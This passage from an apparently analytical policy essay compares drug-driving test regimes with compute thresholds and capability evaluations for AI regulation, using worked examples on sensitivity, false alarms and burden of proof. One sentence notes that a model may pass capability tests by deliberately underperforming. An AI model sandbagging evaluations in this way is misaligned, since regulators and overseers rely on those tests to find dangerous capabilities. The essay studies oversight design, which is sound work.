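Keeping an impairment offence makes sense partly because the saliva kits miss most of the drugs covered by the British limits. The limits cover 17 substances, but the kits in the evaluation detected only cannabis and cocaine. A driver who had taken ketamine would pass, and no laboratory would test their blood unless an officer noticed signs of impairment. Yet officers recorded a roadside impairment test in only 7% of the cases where they used a saliva kit, though some may have left that part of the form blank. Risk Solutions also found that when medical problems or a fear of needles prevented a blood test, officers had collected evidence of impairment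 only about 5% of the time. Officers seem to have skipped the impairment test because the saliva kit was easier, which left prosecutors without evidence of impairment when they needed it.

### Compute, then evaluation

Heim and Koessler recommend the AI version of the sequence, in which training compute determines which developers must evaluate their models, and the results determine which safeguards they need. Unlike a blood test, the evaluation adds a measurement of something closer to the danger.

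Existing laws only partly combine a threshold with a test. The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate models above its compute threshold, but it does not specify which results require which safeguards. California's SB 53 does not require developers with less than $500 million in revenue to test for dangerous capabilities, even if they train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

Ministers set the British drug limits in regulations, and a laboratory with no stake in the result tests the driver's blood. Under the European and Californian laws, the developer chooses the tests, runs them and largely decides what the results mean. *Trust but Verify* defends California's approach but says the state needs a stronger system of evaluation. The state's November review recommended independent testing, which would make the process more like the one for drivers.

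### A worked example

Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A compute threshold has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and every model above it must take a capability test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Suppose also that the test's errors are independent of the threshold's, so the test is equally accurate on both sides of the threshold.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
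|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Above the compute threshold | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Also flagged by the capability test | 14.4 | 4.9 | 75% |

The sequence catches about 14 dangerous models and flags about 5 harmless ones. It misses about 6 dangerous models, 2 because they are below the threshold and 3.6 because they pass the test. Testing all 1,000 models would catch 16 dangerous ones, but it would take 933 more tests and flag 98 harmless models. Applying the threshold first therefore avoids most of the testing and about 93 false alarms, but it misses 1.6 more dangerous models.

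The sensitivity of the whole sequence is 90% × 80%, or 72%. Improving the capability test can raise this only to 90%, because dangerous models below the threshold are never tested. If better algorithms reduced the threshold's sensitivity to 50%, a perfect test would catch only 10 of the 20 dangerous models, and the test in the example would catch 8. A regulator who looked only at the test results might not notice the decline, because the test would still catch 80% of the dangerous models above the threshold.

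### When the errors are related

It is probably too optimistic to assume that the threshold and the test make independent errors. Large models tend to do well on written biology questions whether or not they would help a novice in a laboratory, so a harmless model may both exceed the compute threshold and fail a written safety test because of its size. If the test wrongly flags half of the 49 harmless models above the threshold instead of a tenth, false alarms rise from about 5 to about 25, and the positive predictive value falls from 75% to 37%. In the worst case, the test flags all 49.

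Related errors make less difference to the number of dangerous models caught. If the test detects 16 of the 20, at most two of those 16 can be below the threshold, so the sequence will catch between 14 and 16.

Adding another capability test may not catch the dangerous models that the first one misses. If two tests each have a 20% miss rate and their errors are independent, only 4% of dangerous models will pass both. But a model may pass both by deliberately underperforming, in which case the second test adds little information.

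Canadian drug-driving data illustrate the problem. Public Safety Canada calls the roadside tools highly dependable because a drug recognition examination or blood test usually agrees with a poor result on the roadside exercises. But the examination repeats the walk-and-turn and the one-leg stand, so a sober person with poor balance may fail both times. Examiners do sometimes disagree with the roadside result, and in 2023 they recorded "not impaired" in about 11% of evaluations. A matching blood test is better evidence of drug use, but it doesn't show that the driver was impaired.

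### Repairing a leaking filter

The most obvious repair is to lower the threshold, but this can add many tests while catching few more dangerous models. Suppose a lower threshold flags 19 of the 20 dangerous models, but its specificity falls to 85%. The regulator must then arrange 166 tests instead of 67, and catches on average less than one extra dangerous model. David Sacks objected to a federal threshold of 10^25 over this kind of burden. A lower threshold for one type of model, like the one for biological models in President Biden's executive order, is much less burdensome.

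A threshold that moves with the frontier, such as the one Kumar and Manning considered at a tenth of the largest training run, would keep the number of tests manageable. However, it would rise while the compute needed for any particular capability fell. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold, a capability that takes just enough compute to reach the threshold today will take one twenty-fourth of the threshold amount a year later. This kind of threshold can cover a dangerous capability when it first appears, but will soon stop covering it as more developers acquire it.

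A regulator could instead lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for these improvements. They consider it a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. They also give reasons not to tie the threshold to algorithmic efficiency alone, since the right level depends partly on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand an attack.

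The EU can designate or exempt individual models, which corrects individual mistakes without changing the threshold. Designation works only if officials hear about the dangerous model, and it makes the law less predictable for developers. Both powers also give officials the kind of discretion that Bystranowski and Mungan consider a drawback of flexible rules.

Random checks below the threshold would let a regulator find dangerous models that it had no reason to suspect, but they are an inefficient way to catch individual models. Checking a fifth of the 933 models below the threshold would take about 187 tests and, on average, catch 0.3 dangerous models and produce 19 false alarms. Transformer's objection to testing models that nobody has reason to fear is strongest for these random checks.

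Checks below the line are mainly useful for showing whether the threshold still works. With only 2 dangerous models below the line, a check of this size has about a 29% chance of catching at least one. If the threshold had become less accurate and 10 were below it, the chance would be more than 80%. The regulator would still need closer tests to tell a real discovery from the false alarms. But without these checks, nobody can measure the threshold's sensitivity, and the 90% in the example would be a guess.

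Police in New Zealand can now test any driver for recent drug use without first suspecting them, according to New Zealand Police's *Roadside drug testing operating nationwide* (2026). A laboratory must confirm a positive result before the driver receives a penalty. In the first seven months, 134 of 4,143 screening tests were positive, or about one in 31, compared with more than one in two in the English data, where police mostly tested people they already suspected. The police value the tests as a deterrent as well as for catching people. Random checks might similarly discourage developers from keeping a model just under a threshold, but a saliva test is quick and cheap, while a thorough capability test can take months. A regulator would probably have to use automated tests for most checks and save the slow ones for surprising results.

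The last repair is a duty to report surprising capabilities, whatever a model's training compute. For example, a developer that found its small model was unusually good at designing viruses would have to tell the regulator, who could then require a full evaluation. The duty adds little work because the developer has already found the capability, but a developer can avoid it by not looking for such capabilities. Arnold and Llerena raised this concern about incident reports and proposed minimum requirements for risk assessments. Those requirements would burden the small companies that a compute threshold is meant to spare.

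The next table compares these designs in the same example, on the assumption that developers report one of the two dangerous models below the line, along with 20 harmless ones.

| Design | Models tested | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 67 | 14.4 | 4.9 |
| Original threshold and a duty to report | 88 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Lower threshold | 166 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
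| Original threshold and random checks on a fifth of the rest | 254 | 14.7 | 23.5 |
| No threshold, every model tested | 1,000 | 16 | 98 |

The duty to report looks best, but only if developers are honest and look for dangerous capabilities. Random checks could help, because a developer would be less inclined to hide a capability that the regulator might find.

### Who has to prove what?

Each design also settles who loses when the evidence is unclear.

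| Design | What the authorities must show | What the driver or developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Impairment offence | The driver was impaired and a drug was the cause | Nothing |
| Drug limit | The concentration was above the limit | Grounds for a defence, such as a prescribed medicine |
| EU compute presumption | Training compute was above 10^25 | The model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk |
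| EU designation | The model has high-impact capabilities despite its lower compute | Nothing at first |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute was above 10^26 | Nothing, because proof that the model is harmless would not lift the duties |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | To a judge, that releasing the model might cause catastrophic harm | Nothing at first |
| Safety case before release | Little or nothing | The risk is acceptably low |

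A defence can put a heavy burden on the individual. In Britain, somebody in charge of a parked car while over a drug limit has a defence if there was no likelihood that they would drive before the level fell, but they have to prove it. Drivers may also have to supply evidence against themselves. Canada makes it an offence to refuse a sample without a reasonable excuse, and Perreault found that police brought this charge against 10% of the people accused of drug-driving. A sequence of tests needs a rule like this, because otherwise anyone caught by the filter could decline the next test.

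Authorities can also impose penalties before they have proof. The British government has consulted on suspending the licences of suspected drug drivers while laboratories analyse their blood, according to the Department for Transport's *Christmas crackdown on drug drivers* (2026). This would keep some dangerous drivers off the road until the results came back. But if police had suspended everyone with a positive saliva test in the 2017 evaluation, 30% of those drivers would have temporarily lost their licences without ever being charged.

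The burden of proof matters even more for AI because the tests are weaker. In the worked example, a model that exceeds the compute threshold and then fails the capability test has a 75% chance of being dangerous. One that passes still has a 7.5% chance, nearly four times the average for all models. On this evidence, the state could not block any of the 67 models if it had to prove danger beyond reasonable doubt, but it could block all of them if developers had to show that the chance of danger was below 5%.

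A regulator with tests like these could require stronger evidence for measures that would do more harm if imposed by mistake. The 27% chance that a model above the compute threshold is dangerous justifies stronger security and a proper evaluation, both of which a developer can relax later if the model turns out to be harmless. A 75% chance could justify a delay while experts run slower tests. A permanent ban, or a criminal penalty for the developer, would need stronger evidence than either probability.
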